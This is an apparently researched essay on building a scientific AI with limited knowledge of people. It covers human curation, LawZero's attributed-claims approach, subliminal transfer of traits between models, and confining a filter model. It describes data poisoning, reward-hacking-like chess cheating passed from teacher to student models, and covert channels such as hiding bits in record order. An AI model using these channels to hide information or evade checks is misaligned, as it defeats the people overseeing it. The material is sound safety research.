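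Developers could still inspect the restricted model's internal workings. Garrabrant's argument suggests that they should treat any sign of human-modelling as a warning. The traces in the records make this simple rule harder to apply, because a model that had merely learned about the gap in published z-scores, or about placebos, would also trigger the warning.

### Human curators and formal data

People could do the cleaning instead, which Kumar and Garrabrant's condition allows. Filling in templates for selected papers is a much smaller job than rewriting the whole text of a training set. In biology, expert curators already do something similar when they read papers and enter the findings into shared databases such as UniProtKB, which covers proteins.

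Most papers contain nothing these databases need. Poux, Arighi and colleagues (2017), in *On expert curation and scalability*, judged at most 2% to 3% of indexed biomedical papers suitable for UniProtKB. *Empowering biological knowledgebases* suggests that 3% to 6%, which it puts at 2 to 3 million papers, might suit all such databases together. Its percentages imply slightly fewer papers, so 2 million is a reasonable working figure.

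*AI-driven evidence synthesis* gives 15 to 20 minutes per paper for extracting data by hand, while reviewers in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* took 36 minutes. When ChatGPT filled in the form first, the reviewers needed 13 minutes to check it.

Actual curation is much slower. *Bioinformatics on a national scale* reported in 2017 that about 40 people worked on Swiss-Prot, the expert-curated part of UniProtKB, and that it had covered almost 350,000 papers since 1986. Assuming a constant staff of 40, that is about 280 papers per person per year. This is a rough estimate, because the team was probably smaller at first and partner institutes also contributed.

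The table assumes 2 million papers, one curator per paper and 1,600 working hours a year.

| Method | Time per paper | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, fast | 15 minutes | 310 |
| By hand, slow | 36 minutes | 750 |
| ChatGPT draft, human check | About 13 minutes | 280 |
| Swiss-Prot's past rate | 5.7 hours | 7,100 |

The Swiss-Prot figure is probably the most realistic, because it includes choosing papers and reconciling them with earlier findings. A workforce of 700 could finish in about ten years, which would make it a large but feasible public project. But it would cover only part of biology, and a general scientific AI would need similar projects in chemistry, physics and engineering.

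The approach in the ChatGPT row saves less than it seems to. In the randomised trial *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, an extraction task took an average of 27.5 minutes with help from a language model and 34.5 minutes without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Using the model's drafts also brings a general model back into the pipeline, though a person checks each record.

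Curators also make mistakes and have preferences. In a small test with two medical researchers, *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* found that they extracted 80% of items correctly on their own and 85% with AI help. Curators also choose what to include. *The UniProtKB guide to the human proteome* reports that they used only 15 of the 285 indexed papers on one enzyme when they updated its entry. Many of the rest may have been irrelevant or repetitive, but the curators made that judgment, and the restricted model would learn only from what they kept. Human curation therefore also moves the human-modelling, this time into the curators. Its advantage over a filter is that hundreds of curators are less likely to share one mistake, and nobody has optimised them to produce text that looks neutral.

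Using formal sources removes some of the need to read papers. Trial registries, for example, hold results in fixed fields with little room for argument. But Speich and colleagues found results in registries for 84.5% of company trials and only 10.2% of others, so a restricted model that relied on registries would learn mostly about the treatments that companies chose to test.

Registered Reports address publication bias by having a journal review the question and method and decide whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites a comparison in which 56% of main outcomes were negative in 71 Registered Reports, against 4% in 152 ordinary articles from the same journals. Part of that gap may be because researchers choose the format for riskier ideas. By late 2021 more than 300 journals offered the format, mostly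 in neuroscience and the social and behavioural sciences. Many of the papers with the least publication bias are therefore about people, the subject a restricted model is supposed to know least about.

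## Could the restricted model be given attributed claims instead?

Filter models, human curators and Registered Reports would all reduce the persuasion or bias in the text given to the restricted model. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, would leave the persuasion in and label it. Its planned system, the Scientist AI, would learn that a named source made a claim at a certain time, and would estimate whether the claim was true.

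### From truthification to contextualisation

Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, called this method a "truthification pipeline". It would convert all the training text of today's leading models into true statements. If a statement X might be false, the pipeline would write "someone wrote X", which is true either way. Only statements known to be true, such as proven theorems, would appear as plain facts. Bengio classed tweets, and even the claims in scientific papers, as things somebody said.

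By March 2026 LawZero was calling the method contextualisation. Its argument for the method resembled the case for stripping rhetoric, which is that a model trained on ordinary text picks up people's persuasive habits and false claims. If the internet filled with statements that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would tend to repeat them, whereas a model trained on attributed versions would learn more about the people who make them.

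Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned this into a formal definition. Every record in the training data must be one of two kinds:

- **A factual observation** is a directly measured value, the output of a computation that someone ran, or a proven statement.
- **A communication act** is the fact that a named agent uttered something, together with the source, venue and time. It leaves open whether the content is true.

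A record is a communication act by default. This also works for utterances that cannot be true or false. For example, "Hello!" has no truth value, but "Yoshua uttered 'Hello!'" does.

### One claim in three versions

The fulvestrant trial shows how attribution differs from neutralising.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Fulvestrant was "at least as effective as anastrozole, with efficacy end points slightly favoring fulvestrant" |
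| Neutralised | The trial did not establish a difference in time to progression (hazard ratio 0.92, interval 0.74 to 1.14) |
| Attributed | Osborne and colleagues wrote in 2002 that fulvestrant was "at least as effective as anastrozole, with efficacy end points slightly favoring fulvestrant" |

The attributed version keeps every slanted word, but it would be true even if fulvestrant were the worse drug. A separate record would state that Osborne and colleagues reported a hazard ratio of 0.92.

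Attributing a sentence does not restore what its authors left out, such as the deaths and the trial's first aim. That information would have to come from other records, such as the European regulator's report.

Names and dates also help a system weigh repeated claims. Two later papers repeated "at least as effective", but Osborne was an author of one and Robertson of both. A system given this information has reason not to count the three papers as independent support.

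### Inferring whether a claim is true

The core of the Scientist AI is a predictor, a network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability of a statement given all the records and a neutral starting point. When the predictor must explain why someone made a claim, Bengio and colleagues require it to consider whether the claim is true. They call the claim's truth a latent variable, because no record states it and the system must infer it. A second component, the Explainer, proposes other statements that might help explain the claim, for instance that the authors changed their standard of success after seeing the results.

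Bayes' rule shows what this inference depends on:

P(true | claimed) = P(claimed | true) × P(true) / P(claimed)

Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of matching its rival, and researchers announce a match 90% of the time when there is one. If they also announced a match 45% of the time when there was none, the announcement would raise the probability of a match to 67%. If they did so only 5% of the time, it would raise the probability to 95%. The difference comes entirely from how often researchers announce a match when there is none, and a system can estimate that only if it has some model of researchers.

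Attribution therefore shifts the job of judging rhetoric from the filter to the scientific AI, but it also lets the AI make corrections that a restricted model cannot. The formal set-up includes variables that indicate which statements ended up in the dataset, so the posterior could in principle account for selective publication, as Chen and colleagues did for the MRSA trial.

Bengio and colleagues assume that facts about the world will usually be the best explanations of people's statements, because one fact can account for many of them. This is less certain in a literature where everyone has the same incentive to exaggerate. "The drug works" and "these authors overstate their results" might then explain the papers equally well, and without better evidence the predictor should assign an intermediate probability to the drug working. That would still be better than a filter that produced the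 wrong neutral wording with no indication of uncertainty.

### Knowledge of people without goals

Kumar and Garrabrant wanted powerful systems that do not model people. Bengio and colleagues, by contrast, want the Scientist AI's predictor to model other agents' "planning, deception, and instrumental behavior". They think this is safe if the predictor has no preference about what happens. LawZero compares the predictor to the law of gravity, which predicts where an apple will fall regardless of who is sleeping under the tree.

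The main safeguard is consequence invariance, which means training may reward the predictor for fitting a fixed dataset but never for the effects of its answers on the world. This rules out both reinforcement learning on real outcomes and choosing between saved versions of the model by how well each one did after release. A separate guardrail withholds any answer that, by the predictor's own estimates, would raise the chance of a specified harm too much.

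Bengio and colleagues then prove a limit on how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would still add too much risk with the guardrail in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups with similar training error, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. The proof takes only a few lines once C is assumed to have an upper limit, so the argument depends on whether R and C are both small.

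The case for a small R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. In one example, a chatbot harms 100 users, and the guardrail must misjudge 100 risky turns with each one. If each mistake had a 1% chance and was independent of the others, the probability of all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10^-20,000. Bengio and colleagues call this illustrative, and their theorem does not assume independence. A network's mistakes are often far from independent, because one wrong generalisation can produce the same error in thousands of conversations. Bengio and colleagues accept in their appendix that dangerous predictors could be much less rare if the harmful errors hardly affected the training error.

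A Scientist AI that somehow acquired a bad goal would have a great deal of information about the people it had to deceive, while a restricted model with such a goal would have little. The Scientist AI's safety therefore depends more heavily on the argument that it has no goals.

For the same reason, attributed claims cannot simply replace neutralised ones in a rhetoric-stripping pipeline. Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualisation removes no information from the text and that a good enough predictor could still recover ordinary next-word prediction. If so, the attributed records would contain at least as much information about people as the original papers, so a model trained on them would no longer be restricted in the intended sense.

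LawZero would leave this knowledge in the model and limit what users can ask. Under its March proposal, users could ask only about facts, not about how agents behave, and another copy of the system would screen out forbidden questions. Bengio said in his talk that asking what somebody would say gets the same answer as asking a language model.

### Is labelling easier than neutralising?

Recording who wrote a paper and when is easy, because library catalogues already contain this information and a simple program could copy it. Attributing individual sentences is harder when a paper reports someone else's claim. If a review states that an earlier trial proved a drug safe, the record should attribute that statement to the review, not to the trial. Making that distinction requires some understanding of language but little insight into motives.

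The labeller may also note whether an utterance is a claim about the world. Bengio and colleagues point out that "Red is the best color" looks like such a claim but expresses a preference. The phrase "a promising treatment" could be either. A wrong label does little damage, because the record of the utterance is true whichever label it has.

Deciding what counts as a direct measurement matters much more, and LawZero's examples are inconsistent. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, but researchers inferred this from many studies rather than measuring it directly. Bengio and colleagues treat scientific theories that people communicate as communication acts, so that the predictor can doubt the current consensus. Yet their example of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun, and they let the pipeline's designers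 give some scientific statements factual status.

The hazard ratio of 0.92 is a borderline case. Bengio and colleagues mention observations from medical studies as a source of factual data, but Osborne and colleagues estimated this figure from patient records, and doctors had to judge when each cancer had progressed. If the pipeline had the patient data and reran the analysis, the result would count as the output of a computation. If the pipeline has only the published paper, the figure counts under the strict definition as something Osborne and colleagues reported.

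Labelling a false claim as an observation does much more harm than labelling a real measurement as a claim. The second mistake wastes some evidence, but the predictor can still infer that the claim is true. The first gives a false claim a probability of 1, which no later evidence can lower under Bayes' rule. Bengio and colleagues allow for rare labelling errors, and suggest checking data quality and having the system abstain more often when the stakes are high, but neither remedy removes a false record that the checks have missed.

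A crude labeller could avoid the worse mistake by marking everything in a paper as a communication act. It would need almost no model of people, so attribution is a good way to get around the dependence claim for the filter. But the predictor would then see few examples of plain facts, and it would need a good model of authors to use the rest.

### Who would do the labelling?

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualisation but give no finished algorithm. They call the process automated without saying what would carry it out.

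Interviewing Bengio for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin suggested that language models could label who said what, when and where. They could also draw up a list of verified facts with some human oversight, starting with things that 99.9% of people would agree on. Bengio replied that this was "exactly the plan". So LawZero may well use a general language model in its pipeline too, though for convenience and not because the labelling requires one.

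Wiblin's 99.9% test would also admit a different kind of fact than the formal definition does. Near-universal agreement is evidence of what people believe, and such beliefs have sometimes been wrong. A language model choosing facts by this test would be predicting human opinion, and its choices would enter the data as certainties.

Under the formal proposal, developers would not start the predictor from a pretrained language model, so in that respect it would stay separate from existing ones. Early versions may still start from one. Bengio and colleagues suggest experiments that fine-tune a pretrained model on contextualised data, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematics probably wouldn't apply to the first rough systems.

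### Objections and missing experiments

When asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio said the meaning of the latent variables might drift. The predictor is supposed to learn that "X is true" describes the world. If most of its factual examples were statements that people had checked, it might instead learn something closer to "experts would accept X". The two would usually give the same answer but differ wherever experts share a mistake, which is where an independent scientific AI would be most useful.

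Bengio and colleagues expect other evidence in the data to prevent this, because a wrong meaning would fit badly with measurements, paraphrases and contradictions elsewhere. To test this, they propose pairs of questions that are identical except that one is about a fact and the other is about what someone said.

Another member of Bengio's audience worried about poisoning, where an attacker plants text to corrupt a model. Bengio answered that a planted sentence would be recorded only as something a website had published, and that developers would have to secure the collection process. These defences protect better against a few false claims than against a coordinated campaign. The formal argument assumes that nobody has selected the data to make the trained system cause a particular effect. A company that published dozens of slanted papers to influence a scientific AI's assessment of its drug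 would put that assumption in doubt. The argument also does not rule out attacks on the labeller itself.

In the discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one side raises a general objection to predictors without goals, arguing that the best predictor of complex data may itself be a goal-seeking system because such systems are more general than collections of rules. The other side replies that developers normally make predictors by fitting them to past observations, which does not involve an agent trying to be right. Bengio and colleagues take the second view. They accept that a goal-seeking part could arise inside the network, but argue that it would have to make coordinated errors, which training penalises.

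No experiment on contextualisation appears to have come out by early December 2026. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the formal paper, describes that paper as resting on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

Results from ordinary language models give some reason for caution about attribution. The models that Yun and colleagues tested rated treatments more highly when an abstract contained spin, even when the models could detect it. Adding "the authors wrote that" to each sentence might not have changed this, since readers already know that an abstract's authors wrote it. LawZero expects the benefit to come from training on attributed text from the start. A small trial could fine-tune one copy of a model on ordinary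 abstracts and another on attributed ones, then compare how much spin shifts their ratings.

### Attributing neutralised claims

A rhetoric-stripping pipeline could attribute claims without keeping the persuasive sentences. The filter would still reduce the fulvestrant abstract to its estimates and intervals, but it would also record that Osborne and colleagues reported them. The restricted model could then learn that some sources' estimates tend to shrink in later trials, without seeing how those sources argue. This would give it only a small model of people, like the one it could learn from the gap in published z-scores.

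The records could identify each author by a code number instead of a name. The code would still show which claims share a source, but would make it harder for the restricted model to connect those claims with anything else it learned about the person.

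## Can the filter's own traits pass through text that looks neutral?

A record can be accurate, properly attributed and free of visible slant, and still change the restricted model in a way that no reader would notice. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of the model that wrote its training data (the teacher), even though the data contain no mention of it. This has happened with careful paraphrases of ordinary sentences, which are close to what a filter produces. Whether it would happen to a restricted model is much less clear, because nearly all the experiments fine-tune an existing model, usually a copy of the teacher.

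### The owl experiment

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a language model a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before a conversation) telling it that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy never saw the system prompt. Models trained this way named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, according to Gisler, He and Qiu's *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026). Preferences also passed through computer code. When Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned models to misbehave, those models passed on their misbehaviour through numbers and through worked solutions to maths problems.

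Cloud and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, when a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, training it on the teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher (as summarised in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026).

Suppose both models start with weights w, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change d, so that its weights are w + d. For a given prompt, let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is

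d · (JᵀJd) = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. If the teacher acquired its trait through a training step, d points towards lower error on that training task. The student's step therefore lowers the student's error on the same task, unless Jd is zero.

A student with different starting weights has a different matrix, K, and the trait contributes KᵀJd to its step. The overlap between KᵀJd and d can be positive, negative or zero, so the argument no longer works. Even with identical starting weights, the argument covers only small steps and doesn't show how large the effect will be. It also assumes that the trait is in the teacher's weights, but the love of owls was in a prompt.

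*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) repeats an experiment designed by Cloud and colleagues that illustrates the theorem in a tiny network, without language or pre-training. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits, but it also has three extra outputs that receive no training. A student with the same random starting weights learns only to match those three outputs on images of random noise, yet it becomes able to classify digits without having seen any.

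### Faithful paraphrases

Gisler and colleagues ran the closest test of a paraphrasing filter, using GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. In the system prompt, they told the teacher to love a particular animal and to imbue its answers with that love. They then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as how microscopes magnify small objects, without changing their meaning.

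A second model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95. They also removed paraphrases containing words associated with the animal. A third model checked a sample of the rest and rejected only about 2%. The researchers then fine-tuned the student on 10,000 pairs, each an original sentence and its paraphrase. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on paraphrases from a teacher with no system prompt.

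The table shows how much more often the first student named the animal as its favourite, across 50 questions with 200 answers each.

| Animal | Gain in percentage points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | Yes |
| Eagle | 11.1 | Yes |
| Owl | 3.6 | No |
| Elephant | 2.6 | Yes |
| Wolf | 2.1 | Yes |

Gisler and colleagues then had the teachers paraphrase insults, such as a sentence calling dolphins vicious bullies. Students still came to prefer the animal, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. The same insults paraphrased by a neutral teacher produced no significant change, so reading a lot about the animals does not alone explain the preference. Using the third model's checks and their own reading, the researchers found seven dolphin paraphrases (about 0.3% of those accepted) and two eagle paraphrases that had softened or reversed the insult.

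The paraphrases passed a strict test of meaning and still changed the student, so developers who check only that a filter's output is faithful could miss traits it passes on. But some conditions of the experiment favored the effect. Teacher and student were the same model, and the prompt told the teacher to express its preference, which no developer would tell a filter to do. The model also named dolphins in 31.8% of its answers before any fine-tuning, so the training may have strengthened an existing preference more than it created one.

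The paraphrases may also have carried faint traces of meaning that the judges missed, and no person checked their fidelity systematically. Such traces were missed in a related experiment called phantom transfer. Teacher models prompted to favour something, such as Catholicism, answered ordinary instructions, and a model removed any answer that hinted at the preference. Feng and colleagues found that about one in 200 of the surviving answers contained words like "grace" or "reverence". A newer judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, rejected about half of those answers. When it filtered a regenerated dataset, students named Catholicism about half as often. Some of what looks subliminal is therefore slant that a better judge could have found, but about half the effect remained.

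### The dispute over low-rank fine-tuning

Most of these experiments do not adjust all of a student's weights. They use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction. If W₀ is one of the network's weight matrices, the new matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where α sets the strength of the correction. B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, and A is a short, wide one with r rows. The number r is the rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights, but at rank 8 its correction has only 65,536. The low rank also means that the correction can change the layer's output in only eight independent directions.

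Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect comes from LoRA. They fine-tuned open models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B, on 10,000 number sequences. Preferences passed most strongly at middling LoRA ranks (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and more weakly at very low and very high ranks. They did not pass at all when fine-tuning could change every weight.

They also found that the prompts used in training and testing had to match. At rank 32, a student fine-tuned with Qwen's standard system prompt answered "wolf" 50.4% of the time when tested with that prompt, but 12.9% of the time when the system prompt was empty. The figure before fine-tuning was 8.9%. The trait seemed to depend on wording that appeared in both training and testing, and sometimes the markers that separate conversation turns were enough.

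If Nief and colleagues were right, a restricted model would be at little risk, because training from scratch changes every weight. But they used the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment) for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transmitted preferences most strongly. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher prompted to love cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3%.

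Full fine-tuning mostly needed more data. With 500,000 different sequences, it also produced a strong preference for cats. Repeating 10,000 sequences up to 40 times did not have the same effect. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a small dataset, but as the number of different examples grows, it becomes simpler to learn whatever produced them, in this case a model prompted to love cats.

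This correction matters for the pipeline because a restricted model would read millions of different records and could not memorise them all. The need for matching prompts is only partly reassuring, because every structured claim has the same field names. If users' questions go through the same template, the model would see that shared wording every time it answered. Nobody appears to have tested whether field names can serve as the matching prompt.

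### A direction inside the model

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how numbers can transmit a preference for cats. As a model reads text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a layer's activations can shift the model's behaviour, for instance towards talking about cats.

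Blank and colleagues measured how a prompt about loving cats changed the teacher's activations on average, and used that difference as a steering vector. They then tested whether it accounted for the effect:

- Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers almost eliminated the student's preference.
- Adding the vector to a teacher with no such prompt produced numbers that passed the preference on.
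- Fine-tuning shifted the student's own activations in nearly the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the preference.

The explanation also held for a set of paraphrases. It fills a gap in the simplified theorem by showing how a prompt can act like a small, consistent change to the model.

Steering a model with a vector for cats also changes which numbers it writes. Those changes depend on how that particular model represents things, so the same vector would not help another model predict the numbers. When Blank and colleagues steered OLMo, an open model, with its own vectors, OLMo became worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written.

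The account is less successful at predicting which preferences will pass. In Blank and colleagues' tests, steering Qwen could not bring out preferences for four animals, and those preferences also failed to pass to students. Feng and colleagues later got two of the four, for rabbits and frogs, to pass strongly to Qwen by tuning the learning rate at rank 1. A failed transfer may therefore show only that the training settings were wrong.

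Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, give a stronger reason to distrust failures to transfer a trait. They searched for the system prompt that would make a set of number sequences most probable. In theory, given enough data, this is the prompt that generated the sequences. The search recovered a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It sometimes worked even on data that had not changed the student's preferences in ordinary fine-tuning, so that data still contained information about the animal.

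Developers have the filter, so they could run a similar search on its records. The search would be less reliable here, because a filter's traits come mostly from its training and might not match any short prompt.

### When teacher and student differ

A restricted model would start from different random weights than the filter and would probably have a different design, so the evidence on mismatched pairs of models is more relevant than the main results.

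Cloud and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on numbers from GPT-4.1 did not pick up a preference from it. Feng and colleagues used far more data, a million sequences from a Qwen teacher prompted to love cats, and found a small effect in Llama, another model family. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same data named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers.

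Phantom transfer crosses between model families more easily. Its training text is ordinary language, and any model should be able to pick up the faint traces of meaning in it. This makes free text a riskier output for a filter than numbers.

Tang and colleagues made the most systematic comparison. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models whose starting weights and training data researchers can vary separately. They fine-tuned teacher models to prefer an animal, then fine-tuned student models on numbers the teachers generated. The table shows the share of students that favoured the animal more than every control student did and, among those students, the median increase in the probability of naming it.

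| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median gain among those (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these shares are well above chance, so the effect does not require shared starting weights, but they make a large difference to its size. The typical gain with both differences was under one point, although one student gained 61 points. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

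Students trained on the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its text showed no consistent advantage when their model matched the teacher's. A restricted model would be trained only on finished text, so the weaker results in the table are more relevant to it.

### Preferences and abilities

The pipeline exists to limit what the restricted model knows about people, and the transfer of a favourite animal is little evidence that such knowledge would transfer too. A preference makes a model favour one of several answers it could already give, whereas modelling people is a broad ability. The filter's understanding of people might therefore not pass at all, even if its preferences passed easily.

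*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) tested whether abilities can pass through unrelated text. In one experiment, the researchers trained a Qwen teacher to count letters, then had it answer everyday instructions unrelated to counting or spelling. A student trained on 11,000 of these answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% on letter counting. The score reached 59.8% when the researchers adjusted only the parts of teacher and student that relate words to one another. A control student, trained on answers from the ordinary model, scored 26.6%.

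The student could already count letters, though badly. To test a completely new ability, Dubiński and colleagues trained the teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in the outputs that a model's predictions explain.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.92 |
| Student that learned from the teacher's probabilities | 0.38 |
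| Simple straight-line formula | 0.27 |
| Student that learned from the teacher's text | 0.00 |

The student that saw only text learned to answer in the right format, four whole numbers, but the numbers were useless. The tiny digit-classifying network did gain a new ability, but it learned from the teacher's raw outputs and had the same starting weights as the teacher. Letter counting did not pass between model families either. A Nemotron student trained on the Qwen teacher's answers scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although direct training on counting could raise Nemotron's score to 80.9%.

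These results suggest that a general ability to model people is unlikely to pass from the filter to the restricted model through neutral-looking text. This ability is far more complex than letter counting, and the restricted model would start without it and learn from text written by a different kind of model. The steering-vector account supports the same conclusion. A vector can bring out a fondness for cats only if the model already represents cats, so it would have little to act on in a restricted model with almost no representation of readers' beliefs.

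Dispositions are a more realistic concern. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher model to cheat at a computer chess task, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. These students were copies of the same model and learned from the teacher's probabilities, so a restricted model would be much less exposed. But a model can tend to take shortcuts without knowing much about people, so keeping the restricted model ignorant of psychology would not protect against this. Someone could also tamper with the filter to try to pass on a trait.

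### What carries over to training from scratch

Nobody appears to have tested either kind of transfer in a language model trained from scratch on another model's rewritten text. Tang and colleagues came closest by fine-tuning copies of Pythia, saved at different points during its pre-training, as teachers and students. In the number experiments, early copies transmitted and acquired preferences only weakly, and the effect rose sharply in later copies. When students learned from probabilities instead, copies saved after 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps acquired almost none of the preference, but those saved after 4,000 steps acquired it.

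A restricted model might likewise be unaffected at first and become susceptible as it learned more. The comparison is loose, because Pythia's copies had learned from ordinary human text before fine-tuning, whereas a restricted model would form its concepts from the filter's records. Traits might then pass less easily, because they would have nothing to attach to, or more easily, because the filter's habits would be present from the start of training.

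The amount of data is the main reason for concern. Feng and colleagues found that mixing unaffected answers into the phantom transfer data weakened the effect, but one filter would write the whole collection, with no unaffected text mixed in. They also used at most a million sequences, which is small compared with a training set drawn from the scientific literature.

Structured claims should help, because they leave the filter fewer choices. If two filters with different traits would produce exactly the same record from a paper, neither trait can pass through it. But even a little freedom may be enough. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's sequences with random ones that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the effect survived, though in OLMo only 5% to 36% did. A filter has no such freedom with estimates and intervals, because it copies them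 from the paper, but it has some in entries that require judgment. Many entries varied from run to run in Romanov and colleagues' extraction test, and a trait could affect what the filter writes in them.

A direct test would be affordable with small models. Researchers could give two copies of a filter different preferences, have both convert the same papers, and train a new model from scratch on each set of records. To test whether the ability to model people passes through the records, they would need filters that differ in that ability, such as a general language model and a set of rules, and they would need to correct both sets of records to contain the same facts. They could then compare how well the new models predict people's choices in psychology experiments, and how quickly each one improves with a little extra training.

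The test for preferences should cover more than the exact trait given to the filter. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a teacher prompted to like emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 75.3% of their 900 comparisons, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. A filter tuned to please its raters might give a restricted model a related tendency by the same process, and nobody may have thought to measure it.

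## What would isolating the two models achieve?

The filter can influence the restricted model through text and in other ways. Isolation means limiting what can pass between the two models in either direction. There are five routes to consider, and closing or narrowing each one has a drawback.

| Route | Measure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting weights | Use separate model families | The restricted model can't build on a relative of the filter |
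| Cleaned text | Use fixed fields, with values copied from the paper and checked | The records lose whatever doesn't fit the fields |
| Choice of papers | Include papers by a fixed rule, in random order | Some poor papers get in |
| Grading during training | Don't let the filter grade | Developers need another source of feedback |
| Live queries | Send records one way, in batches | New papers wait for the next batch |

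### The confinement problem

Computer security researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data without it passing the data to the program's owner. The program could save the data to a file, send it in a message, or hide it in the bill for its services. It could also vary its load on the computer, so that another program could work out the data from the slowdowns. Lampson called paths like this last one, which nobody intended for communication, covert channels.

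In Lampson's problem the secret belongs to the customer, while in the pipeline the filter's knowledge of people and its own traits must not leak, but his remedies still apply. The strictest is total isolation, in which the program calls no other program. He thought this impractical, and a filter that passed nothing on would be useless. He also required a confined program to keep no memory between uses. A filter that started afresh with each paper could not adjust one record to suit the previous one, though it might use different names for the same drug in different records unless the template had a fixed vocabulary.

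Another remedy, masking, lets the customer determine everything that goes into a channel. In the pipeline, the paper and the template's rules would determine each entry. Where closing a channel is impractical, Lampson suggested limiting its capacity. For example, restricting the form of the bill would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Fixed fields limit how much a filter can leak in the same way.

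The pipeline has covert channels too. A filter that could choose the order of 2 million records could encode about 39 million bits in the order alone. A simple program that shuffles the records would remove this channel and would take very little compute.

### Why some influence must remain

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed a stricter standard called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. To test this, as Rushby (1992) explains in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, take the full sequence of actions, delete those of the first group and compare the outputs. For the pipeline, the requirement would be

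model(all actions) = model(all actions except the filter's).

The pipeline cannot meet it. Without the filter's actions there would be no records, and the restricted model would learn nothing.

Rushby studied systems in which some information has to flow. One of his examples is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a public network. The text of each message must go through the encryption unit, but its address takes a bypass because the network has to read it. The security policy allows only these two paths. A similar policy for the pipeline would let the filter reach the restricted model only through a checking program. But a checker that approved everything would satisfy this policy. Rushby treats the required behavior of the units on the permitted paths as a separate problem.

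*Declassification*, by Sabelfeld and Sands, reviews ways to define what a system may release. Under one definition, any two secrets that agree on the permitted information must produce the same output. For the pipeline, this means that any two filters given the same paper should produce the same record. This goal is realistic because it allows the filter to act but makes its individual character irrelevant.

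Sabelfeld and Sands also show how small releases add up. Suppose a shop's system is allowed to reveal four digits of a credit card number at each purchase. If an attacker can choose which four, a few purchases will reveal the whole number. Developers therefore need to add up a filter's freedom across the whole collection, not just in one record.

### Two limits on what can pass

The limit on what the restricted model can learn about people, known as the data processing inequality, holds only if the records are its sole source, which is what isolation is meant to ensure. If a grader also influences training, the limit for knowledge of authors rises from I(authors; records) to

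I(authors; records) + I(authors; grades | records).
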